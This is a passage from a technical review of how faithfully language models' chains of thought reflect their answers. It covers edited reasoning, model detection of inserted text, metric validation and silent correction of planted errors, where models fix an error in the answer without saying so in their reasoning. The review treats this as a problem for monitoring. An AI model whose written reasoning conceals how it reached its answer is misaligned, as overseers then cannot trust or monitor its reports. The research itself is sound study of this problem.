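Somov and colleagues tested this with two sets of extra instructions. The milder set warned the model that the form might have been altered and told it to prioritize the form over the original context. The stronger set called the form the "ultimate truth", told the model to follow it even against common sense, and said that only compliance with the form mattered.

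For Qwen-3 8B, the stronger warning raised $F_{\text{Strong}}$ (agreement with the form both before and after the edit) from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Somov and colleagues conclude that stronger instructions bring limited and inconsistent improvements.

Neither result is strong evidence about how the model handles a conflict between form and input. On grading, the model's agreement with its own unedited forms also rose by 11 points, from 0.63 to 0.74, so the warning seems to have made the model apply forms more consistently in general. On fact-checking, agreement with its own unedited checklists fell from 0.72 to 0.44, and accuracy fell to 39%, which is worse than guessing between two verdicts. Many of the outputs were probably not readable verdicts, as seems to have happened with Qwen3-235B on the same task.

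Other models provide better evidence. This table shows how often each one's answer matched the edited form, without a warning and with the stronger one:

| Model | Grading | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.21 → 0.57 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.41 → 0.28 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.77 → 0.86 | 0.57 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.84 |
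| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.85 |

On fact-checking, the share of edited checklists that Qwen-3 32B followed rose by 24 percentage points after the warning, while its agreement with its own checklists barely changed (0.85 to 0.84). The model could therefore apply checklists it had not followed before, so an inability to compute the verdict can't explain most of its original failures. Most of them probably happened because the model relied on the claim and evidence instead of a checklist that looked suspicious.

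The code-trace results don't fit the explanation that Qwen3-235B used the traces but rejected the edited ones as mistakes. If it had, an instruction to trust the traces should have made it follow more of the edited ones. It followed 16% of them without a warning and 15% with the stronger warning, even though the warning raised its rate on grading from 83% to 91%. More likely, the model worked out the result from the source code, although the instruction may also have been too weak to override code that plainly contradicted the trace.

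### Training the model to follow edits

The preference training that Somov and colleagues gave Qwen-3 8B, and also Llama-3.1 8B, used pairs of responses to the same edited prompt. One response gave the answer the form implied ($y_w$), and the other stubbornly kept the original answer ($y_l$). The method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts a model to favour the first over the second:

$$h = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}})\big)\big].$$

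Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, so h measures how strongly the model prefers the compliant response. The subscript θ marks the model in training, and "ref" marks the original model. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the model prefers the compliant response more strongly than the original model did.

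| Task | Qwen-3 8B: F_Strong | Qwen-3 8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1 8B: F_Strong | Llama-3.1 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.17 → 0.34 |
| Fact-checking | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
| Table queries | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.46 → 0.76 |
| Code traces | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.22 → 0.34 | 0.24 → 0.49 |

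Qwen's grading result is the clearest success. Llama's gain on code traces is uncertain because its score varied widely across three training runs (standard deviation 0.14).

The fact-checking result for Qwen is worse than the nearly flat $F_{\text{Strong}}$ suggests. After training, the model agreed with its own checklists 93% of the time and with both versions 29% of the time. The overlap between two events can't be smaller than the sum of their probabilities minus 1, so

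$$F_{\text{OOD}} \le F_{\text{Strong}} + 1 - F_{\text{ID}} = 0.29 + 1 - 0.93 = 0.36.$$

The model therefore followed at most 36% of the edited checklists, compared with 41% before the training meant to make it follow them. Its accuracy was 92%, higher than the 83% it achieved without a checklist before training. The training seems to have improved its verdicts, or at least made them readable, without making it follow the checklist more. Better fact-checking may also have led the model to reject more of the false checklists, which would have worked against the training.

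### Obeying an edit and using the original step

Even when instructions or training get a model to follow an edit, this doesn't prove that the model used the original step. Suppose a model grades the student's answer directly, then checks the form and adopts the form's total if it differs from its own grade. The unedited form's total matches the model's grade of 7, so that grade comes from the student's answer. When the total is edited to 10, the model gives a 10 instead.

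A model can also do the reverse. It may normally add up the form but return to the student's answer when the form looks wrong, much as GPT-OSS-20B seemed to discount the altered sums of Kang and colleagues. There are then four cases:

| Source of the original 7 | Response when the form looks wrong | Grade after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The form | Follows the form | 10 |
| The student's answer | Follows the form | 10 |
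| The form | Returns to the student's answer | 7 |
| The student's answer | Keeps that grade | 7 |

The grade after the edit depends only on how the model responds to the conflict. Both models that give a 10 causally rely on the form, since changing it changes the grade, and that is enough for a teacher who wants corrections to the form to affect the grade. But only one of them used the form to reach the original 7. Further edits to the form can't distinguish the two models, because both always give the total it implies. An experimenter would need evidence from inside the original run, such as whether a probe can read the grade from the model's activations before it has filled in the form.

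Adding a warning that tells the model to trust the form makes how often it follows edited forms an even poorer guide to how it ordinarily uses them, because most prompts contain no such instruction. The stronger warning raised the share of edited grading forms that Llama-3.2 3B followed from 21% to 57%, but the model's agreement with its own unedited forms fell from 28% to 18%.

### Do models notice the edits?

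If models could recognise edited text, they might treat it differently from their own, and the tests would measure that special treatment. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, looked for this ability in GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They used six kinds of change:

- inserting one irrelevant step
- deleting one step
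- deleting the second half of the chain
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole text supplied to the model
- replacing the chain with another model's

In the detection tests, half the chains were changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did no better than chance when they weren't warned about possible changes. Even with a warning, they usually did only modestly better than chance, and often not by a statistically significant margin. On graduate-level science and general exam questions, they mostly failed to notice even when half of a chain had been deleted. They were also about as good at detecting changes to other models' chains as to their own, which suggests that they look for odd reasoning rather than recognising their own style.

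In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. On the general exam questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. The inserted step was a sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which is easy to spot in a statistics problem. When the researchers inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, accuracy at detecting a change fell well below 50%. A model that always answered "not modified" would score 50%, so these models must have raised more false alarms than correct detections or failed to give a readable verdict.

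Less reassuringly, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some frontier models, when asked, could distinguish text inserted into their side of a conversation from text they had written. The models rarely mentioned the inserted text without being asked, which agrees with the chance-level results of Napa and colleagues.

Several differences could explain why the models in the second study did better when asked. That study included closed models that Napa and colleagues couldn't test because the providers don't let users insert reasoning. Its main experiment used questions of taste on which each model had a stable preference, and the inserted text often argued for the opposite choice. A model may find it easier to spot an opinion it doesn't hold than a missing step in a chemistry problem. The wording of the question also mattered, and in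 some of the longer transcripts, models noticed formatting left by the testing software. The two studies are therefore compatible, but neither gives a general rate at which models notice edits.

A test of reliance needs to check whether the model resists an edited step, rather than whether it notices the edit. Wang and colleagues found that models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Differences in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while differences in preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. Replacing a step with text the model could plausibly have written might therefore prevent detection without preventing resistance. None of the six changes that Napa and colleagues made was designed to contradict the question. A flipped rubric item does contradict it, and a model can reject a false step like this as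 a mistake without suspecting that anyone else wrote it.

An edit can also change a model's behaviour even when its content is harmless. Von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt about what came before. After they paraphrased a chain, the rate in the model's continuation was about 8%, apparently because the paraphrase had removed the hedges and the model copied the more confident style. When they paraphrased only the first tenth of the chain, four of five models wrote about 60% less reasoning. Of all the edits they tried, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. Researchers who treat a changed answer after a paraphrase as evidence of a hidden code would misinterpret this effect.

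### Correcting an error without saying so

Models that reject a planted error don't always mention it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write an arithmetic error for each problem and placed it at the start of the tested model's thinking. In one case the error was 3 + 4 = 6. The model carried the error through its thinking to a total of $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18.

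On grade-school mathematics, three DeepSeek models with 8 to 32 billion parameters made silent corrections like this in 55 to 78% of cases. Their thinking reached the right conclusion in less than 6%. For Qwen3-4B, the thinking recovered in 42.7% of cases, and only the answer recovered in 20.1%. Phan and colleagues call recovery in the thinking explicit, but they sorted cases by whether the thinking's conclusion was right, so thinking that returned to the right numbers without mentioning the error would also count as explicit.

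A model might get the right answer by ignoring its thinking and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, and silent corrections still occurred. This shows that a model can repair the error from the remaining reasoning, but not that it does so when it can also read the question. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the pattern also appeared on new, non-public problems.

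Some evidence suggests that the models register the error internally. Phan and colleagues averaged the activations at the answer over runs with a silent correction, then subtracted the average over ordinary runs. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations made the model better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. In the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the words the vector promoted most strongly included "Wait" and "however".

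Planted errors probably exaggerate how often silent correction happens in normal use. Phan and colleagues report that without planted errors, silent corrections occurred on at most 1.9% of questions, but on most questions there was no error to correct. Judging by the reported figures, the models still answered correctly on 5 to 11% of the grade-school problems where their thinking went wrong by itself. This is far below the rate for planted errors, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because models tend to make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, while the experimenters planted errors in easy problems too.

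The distinction between open and silent correction comes from *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024). They changed a number in correct solutions to word problems and labelled the models' responses by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the model identified the error (open correction) and unfaithful if it didn't (silent correction). GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent ones, while Claude made many more silent corrections and slightly fewer open ones.

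Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. One mechanism could produce the same pattern if models vary in how readily they report what they detect. Let d be the probability that a model detects and corrects an error, and q the probability that it then mentions the correction:

$$P(\text{open}) = dq, \qquad P(\text{silent}) = d(1-q).$$

If a larger error raises d from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 0.4 to 0.8, open corrections rise from 20% to 64% and silent ones fall from 30% to 16%. This account also fits another experiment from the same paper, in which asking the models to notice and fix mistakes had little effect on how often they recovered but increased open corrections and generally reduced silent ones.

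Whether a score should include corrections depends on what it measures. Suppose that after an edit, 40 of 100 continuations give the answer the edit implies, 30 openly correct the edit, 20 silently keep the original answer and 10 give some other answer. The implied answer appears in 40% of all continuations. Leaving out the open corrections raises this to 40 out of 70, or 57%, which is a fairer estimate of how often the model follows a step it hasn't visibly rejected. Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate either figure.

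Silent corrections belong in the denominator of both rates because the answer didn't follow the step as written. The model may have repaired the step using other steps, so a silent correction doesn't prove that it bypassed its reasoning as a whole. For monitoring, Xiong et al. and Han et al. have good reason to count silent corrections as failures, although a monitor could still notice that the thinking ended at $20 and the answer was $18.

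## Whether the metrics agree, and how to check them

Every way of measuring reliance assumes something about how a model would behave if it used its reasoning. To check a metric, researchers need cases where they already know the right score, but they can't directly observe how a large language model reached an answer, so they use substitutes. They edit a model's knowledge so that they know which explanation fits it, ask people to label reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, compare two models that other evidence has already ranked, or check whether different metrics agree.

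### Editing a model's knowledge

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one version to hold that she is a researcher and the other to hold that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" fits the first version, and the same sentence with "lawyer" doesn't. A good metric, applied to the first version, should therefore give the researcher explanation the higher score. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a metric F ranks correctly:

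$$D(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[F(\text{fitting}_i) > F(\text{unfitting}_i)\big].$$

The benchmark has four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies between cities and countries, counting the objects in a category, and answering questions that combine several facts. The table gives the scores for Qwen-2.5-7B / Gemma-2-9B. The first four metrics are the damage tests of Lanham and colleagues, scored by changes in probability. CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation.

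| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
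| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

On the same fact-checking questions, the filler-token metric scored 0.824 for Qwen and 0.280 for Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, significantly above 0.5 in five of its eight results. No metric was significantly above 0.5 on the questions that combine several facts.

The filler-token figures have a simpler meaning than they seem to. The score is the probability of the answer after the explanation, minus its probability after a row of dots. If the same dots replace both explanations, they cancel out when we compare the two scores:

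$$F(\text{researcher}) - F(\text{lawyer}) = P(\text{no} \mid \text{researcher}) - P(\text{no} \mid \text{lawyer}).$$

The 0.824 then means that in 82% of pairs, Qwen was more confident in "no" after the explanation that matched its edit. Gemma was usually more confident after the one that didn't match. Perhaps the mismatched explanation added a second reason for "no", since neither a researcher nor a lawyer is a singer.

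This also means the benchmark doesn't test causal reliance. Suppose the first version of the model answers no because of the sentence "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer", which contradicts the model's own knowledge. A sound measure of reliance should give that sentence a high score, but the benchmark would count that score against the metric. Diagnosticity is better suited to checking whether a metric identifies the explanation that matches a model's knowledge.

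### Why some metrics score near zero

Two other metrics did far worse. The counterfactual edits test adds a word to the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. It scored 0.000 on every task with both models. Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, scored between 0.005 and 0.077. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the metrics often fail to beat their baseline of 0.5.

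That baseline is wrong for these two metrics. The formula requires the fitting explanation to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure, and metrics with only two or three possible scores produce many ties. A metric that labeled each explanation faithful at random, with probability q, would rank a pair correctly with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. A metric that gave every explanation the same score would score zero.

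Filler tokens show how much this matters. On fact-checking with Qwen, the test scored 0.824 when it used probabilities and 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Giving half credit for ties would restore 0.5 as the chance level:

$$D_{\text{half}} = P\big(F(\text{fitting}) > F(\text{unfitting})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

If the yes/no version ranked 0.8% of pairs correctly, 0.4% wrongly and tied on the rest, it would score 0.502. A result near zero therefore shows that a metric rarely distinguishes the two explanations, which is a weakness. It doesn't show that the metric tends to rank the wrong one higher.

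### Whether the edits worked

The benchmark also depends on the edits. If the model doesn't really hold that Rihanna is a researcher, the researcher explanation doesn't fit it either. Suppose a share a of the pairs have the right label, and a metric would rank a share d of them correctly if every label were right. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the metric's errors, the measured score is

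$$D = ad + (1-a)(1-d).$$

When half the labels are wrong, every metric scores 0.5, however good it is.

Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring how often the model predicted the fitting explanation better than the unfitting one (lower perplexity). The rate was close to 100% on fact-checking but below 50% on analogies, so the analogy scores don't tell us much about the metrics. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 for Gemma on analogies is hard to interpret as success. In every analogy pair, one explanation describes a city as the capital of its country and the other only as being in that country. A metric sensitive to this wording difference could score very high or very low without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

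In the main experiments, the edit was a sentence in the prompt, so the researchers changed the input X and left the knowledge in the weights as it was. The explanation that fits the edit therefore repeats words the model has just read, which would make it less surprising even if the model's beliefs hadn't changed.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that edits the weights. With Qwen on fact-checking, switching to MEMIT lowered the filler-token score from 0.824 to 0.459 and the early-answering score from 0.752 to 0.484. They nevertheless report a correlation of 0.91 between the metrics' scores under the two kinds of edit, and conclude that the choice of edit makes no significant difference. The correlation is high because two of the eight scores, those for counterfactual edits and simulatability, are near zero under both kinds of edit. Without those two, it is −0.37. On analogies,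 it is still about 0.89 without them, so the agreement there is real, but the edits look least successful on that task.

### Human labels

People can label reasoning without editing the model. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions of logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. They then used Cohen's kappa to compare the labels with the verdicts of eleven automatic methods. Kappa uses the same correction for chance as for two-way verdicts, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If a method agrees with the experts on 80% of chains and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5.

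Four of the methods damage the reasoning, and each has 16 kappa values, one for every combination of model and question set. On average, kappa was 0.20 for adding mistakes, 0.14 for paraphrasing, 0.09 for removing steps and 0.06 for early answering. Eighteen of the 64 values were negative. The highest was 0.54, for adding mistakes to Llama's algebra, where later steps depend closely on earlier ones.

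Many of the individual values are too noisy to interpret. A method that labeled chains at random should have a kappa near zero, but in this study its values ranged from −0.21 to 0.07. The −0.11 for early answering on Llama's logic answers is therefore compatible with no relationship. The main results table instead gives F1, which combines precision and recall, and there early answering scores higher than random guessing on the same chains (48.6 against 35.4). Tests that share a name can also measure different things. In this benchmark, a paraphrase may distort the meaning, and an unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, whereas Lanham and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning and treated a changed answer as a sign of a problem.

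A language model that judged each chain as a whole matched the experts much better, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and algebra. But the model and the experts used the same text and similar definitions, so their agreement may reflect only shared criteria for what good reasoning looks like.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning process, so they label "observable signals" such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. These are mostly faults in the writing. In one example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It explained that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that the word didn't stand for anything. Experts marked this as unfaithful, saying the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from the etymology.

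The two experts' final agreement was high, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.97, but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. They could also agree and both be wrong, since neither could see the process they were judging. They called 52% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, or the experts may have found it easier to spot faults in chains that led to wrong answers.

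Human labels can't establish whether an answer depends on its reasoning, because the same text can appear in either case. Suppose an engineer lets a model write its reasoning, then blocks its attention to that reasoning when it answers, and the answer stays the same. A reader would see identical text in both cases and would have to give it the same label, although the second answer can't depend on the reasoning. Readers can still notice when an answer contradicts the reasoning before it, which is useful evidence about self-consistency.

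### A pair of models with a known order

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests its metrics on two models whose faithfulness it ranked separately. Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered graduate-level science questions with hints, and the researchers kept the questions on which the hint changed the answer. Four language models then judged whether the reasoning credited the hint. Qwen's did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so a good metric should rate Qwen as more faithful.

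The entropy measure of sufficiency and both gradient shares ranked the models in the expected order. KL-Nec, the change in the answer's probabilities when the model can't read its reasoning, ranked them in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable by itself and adopt the gradient shares as their main metrics. They also have doubts about KL-DE, the corresponding measure for the question, because in a model trained to repair code it varied strongly with how certain the model was of its answer.

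Two models provide only one comparison, and an irrelevant metric would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The two gradient shares are parts of one total, so they are nearly a single test. Statistical significance shows that the models differ on a metric but not why. The length of the reasoning could be one reason, because the reasoning's gradient share is a sum over its tokens and so tends to grow with length.

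A bigger problem is that the ranking comes from a mention rate, which doesn't measure reliance. Qwen may mention hints more often but depend less on what it writes. If so, KL-Nec ranked the two models correctly by reliance and the gradient shares didn't.

The same paper's experiment with changing the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning provides a better check. The researchers ran it on a small model during its training on arithmetic, and compared how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities:

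$$\frac{|KL_{\text{reasoning}}| - |KL_{\text{prompt}}|}{|KL_{\text{reasoning}}| + |KL_{\text{prompt}}|}.$$

Shifts of 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.3 for the prompt give a score of −0.5, so the copy in the prompt matters more. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the score became increasingly negative. With three of the four modified training methods, it stayed near or above zero, and the gradient shares also indicated more dependence on the reasoning. This check supports the gradient shares better than the comparison of Qwen with DeepSeek, because it compares the metrics with an intervention and all the versions come from the same base model. However, it covers only one small model on one task.

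### The same test with a different edit

A metric should at least give similar results under different but equally reasonable edits. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this in *ICE* on explanations that highlight the most important words in an input. They kept the highlighted words, a fifth of the input, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They counted how often the highlighted words preserved the model's answer better than random words did.

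In one example, a model scores the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for positivity and an empty review 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 if the experimenter deletes the other words and 0.61 if they replace them. These two words therefore preserve either 79% or 39% of the score difference between the full review and the empty one.

The gap was largest for Llama-3.2 3B on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its highlighted words beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Qwen's results on the same task were almost identical with the two edits (77.3% and 77.5%). Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence, so most verdicts didn't depend on the edit.

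In 18 of 56 deletion tests, the highlighted words did worse than random ones, although several of these results were within two points of 50%. The scores also had no detectable correlation with the words that people marked as important (|r| below 0.04).

Basu and Chakraborty extended the comparison with random deletions to written reasoning in 120 tests of ten models. The older measure, the raw effect of a deletion, disagreed with this comparison in 44% of cases, and the raw score was nearly always the more favorable. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw score of 0.95 on everyday-knowledge questions but beat random deletions only 19% of the time.

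This control is valuable, but it tests whether some parts of the reasoning matter more than others. If a calculation needs every step, deleting the selected steps can't have a larger effect than deleting random ones, even though the answer depends on them all. Finding no larger effect is therefore weak evidence that the answer bypasses the reasoning.

The size of the deleted unit can reverse how models rank. On 50 grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.13 for necessity when the researchers tested individual tokens and 0.80 when they tested whole steps. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.48 for tokens and 0.08 for steps. These results are preliminary, but they show that two papers could report "necessity" for the same models and rank them in opposite orders.

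### Two metrics on the same hinted answers

In their study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava took the chains of thought that had failed the mention test and applied two other metrics to them. One replaced the reasoning with dots, and the other made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. A chain passed if the answer changed. These are results for the hint that gives a professor's opinion:

| Model and questions | Passed with dots | Passed with unlearning |
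|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA | 12 of 68 (18%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OpenBookQA | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC Easy | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, OpenBookQA | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, StrategyQA | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |

Much of the gap between 18% and 84% comes from the different denominators. The unlearning test applies only if the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. The dots test counts a chain as faithful only if replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer. The chains eligible for unlearning will therefore mostly be those that failed the dots test. In the first row, 56 chains failed the dots test and 56 were eligible for unlearning.

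If a chain can be scored by both metrics and passes one, it will almost always fail the other. This disagreement comes from how the metrics are defined, so more careful measurement wouldn't remove it. The dots metric tests whether the answer needs the text, while the unlearning metric tests whether an answer given without the text draws on the same knowledge.

Two of the study's metrics, which use different formulas, also show some agreement. If we leave out Llama-3-8B, which often wrote empty reasoning, dots changed the answer more often with the black-squares hint than with the metadata hint in nine of ten comparisons. This matches the ordering from the study's mediation analysis. However, both metrics work by changing the text, so they could share the same flaws.

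### Training on one metric and testing on another

Sun and colleagues trained models on one damage test and scored them on the others. They also tested transfer between the damage tests and unlearning. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them with one metric, and trained models on the highest-scoring chains, either alone or contrasted with the lowest-scoring ones.

Training on a damage test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning score raised scores on text-based metrics, including CC-SHAP, in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness are linked and that the unlearning score is the more dependable training target.

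These counts include gains of any size, and the gains were small. The unlearning score here is the share of steps whose removal from the model's knowledge changes the answer. On OpenBookQA, training with filler tokens raised this score by 0.040, or four more steps in every hundred, which was 83% of the gain from training on the score directly. Training with added mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

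The gains could also come from the models assigning higher probability to their answers. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every trained model, by 6 to 8 points on average. When a model gives its answer a higher probability, that probability has further to fall when someone damages the reasoning, so several scores could rise together without any change in how the model uses its reasoning. Training a model on randomly chosen chains would show how much of the improvement comes from training in general.

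Paraphrasing results differed from those of the other damage tests. When models were trained on added mistakes, their paraphrasing scores got worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests are in tension, since a model scores well on the added-mistakes test by changing its answer and on the paraphrasing test by keeping it. Eight or more of 12 would happen by chance about 19% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence.

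Sun and colleagues merged pairs of Llama models that they had trained on different tests. The merger of the early-answering and filler-token models scored 0.38 on both tests, up from the untrained model's 0.12 on early answering and 0.15 on filler tokens. But the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal of zero in all six merged models. The merged models may have become more sensitive to any change in their reasoning, including changes meant to preserve its meaning. That would raise three of the four scores without making the models rely more on what the reasoning says.

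### One noisy property or several

The metrics may be noisy measures of a single property, with most of their disagreement coming from small samples, crude yes/no scores and odd replacement text. The gap between 0.008 and 0.824 on the same filler-token test supports this reading, as do the wide swings in kappa for random labels and the 44-point effect of replacing words instead of deleting them. The transfer between unlearning and the damage tests also fits, unless it is a by-product of greater confidence.

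The metrics may instead be sound measures of different properties. The best evidence for this is that positive results on the dots and unlearning tests are nearly mutually exclusive, which noise can't explain. Paraphrasing scores also move in the opposite direction from scores on the other damage tests. That fits this reading too, because independent noise would weaken a relationship between two metrics but not reverse it.

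Repeating each metric on the same questions would help to separate the two readings. If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the correlations of two metrics with their own repeats, and ρ is the correlation between the properties they measure, the correlation we should observe between them is

$$r_{ab} = \rho\sqrt{R_a R_b}.$$

If repeated runs of one metric correlate at 0.8 and repeated runs of the other at 0.5, the two metrics should correlate with each other at only about 0.63, even if they measure the same property. An observed correlation of 0.6 would therefore be no reason to think they measure different properties, but a correlation of 0.1 would be a strong reason. This estimate assumes that the two metrics' errors are unrelated. Shared flaws, such as odd replacement text, could make the metrics correlate even if they measure different properties.

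Neither reading fits every result. On fact-checking and counting, early answering and filler tokens ranked Gemma's explanations in the wrong order more than half the time, which is hard to attribute to noise. And a score that rises with any disturbance isn't a sound measure of reliance. But the second reading is right about the broadest division. If we again block a model's attention to its finished reasoning when it answers, the answer can no longer rely on that text, so replacing the text with dots should change nothing beyond ordinary sampling variation. The unlearning score would stay the same, because the model never sees its reasoning in that test.
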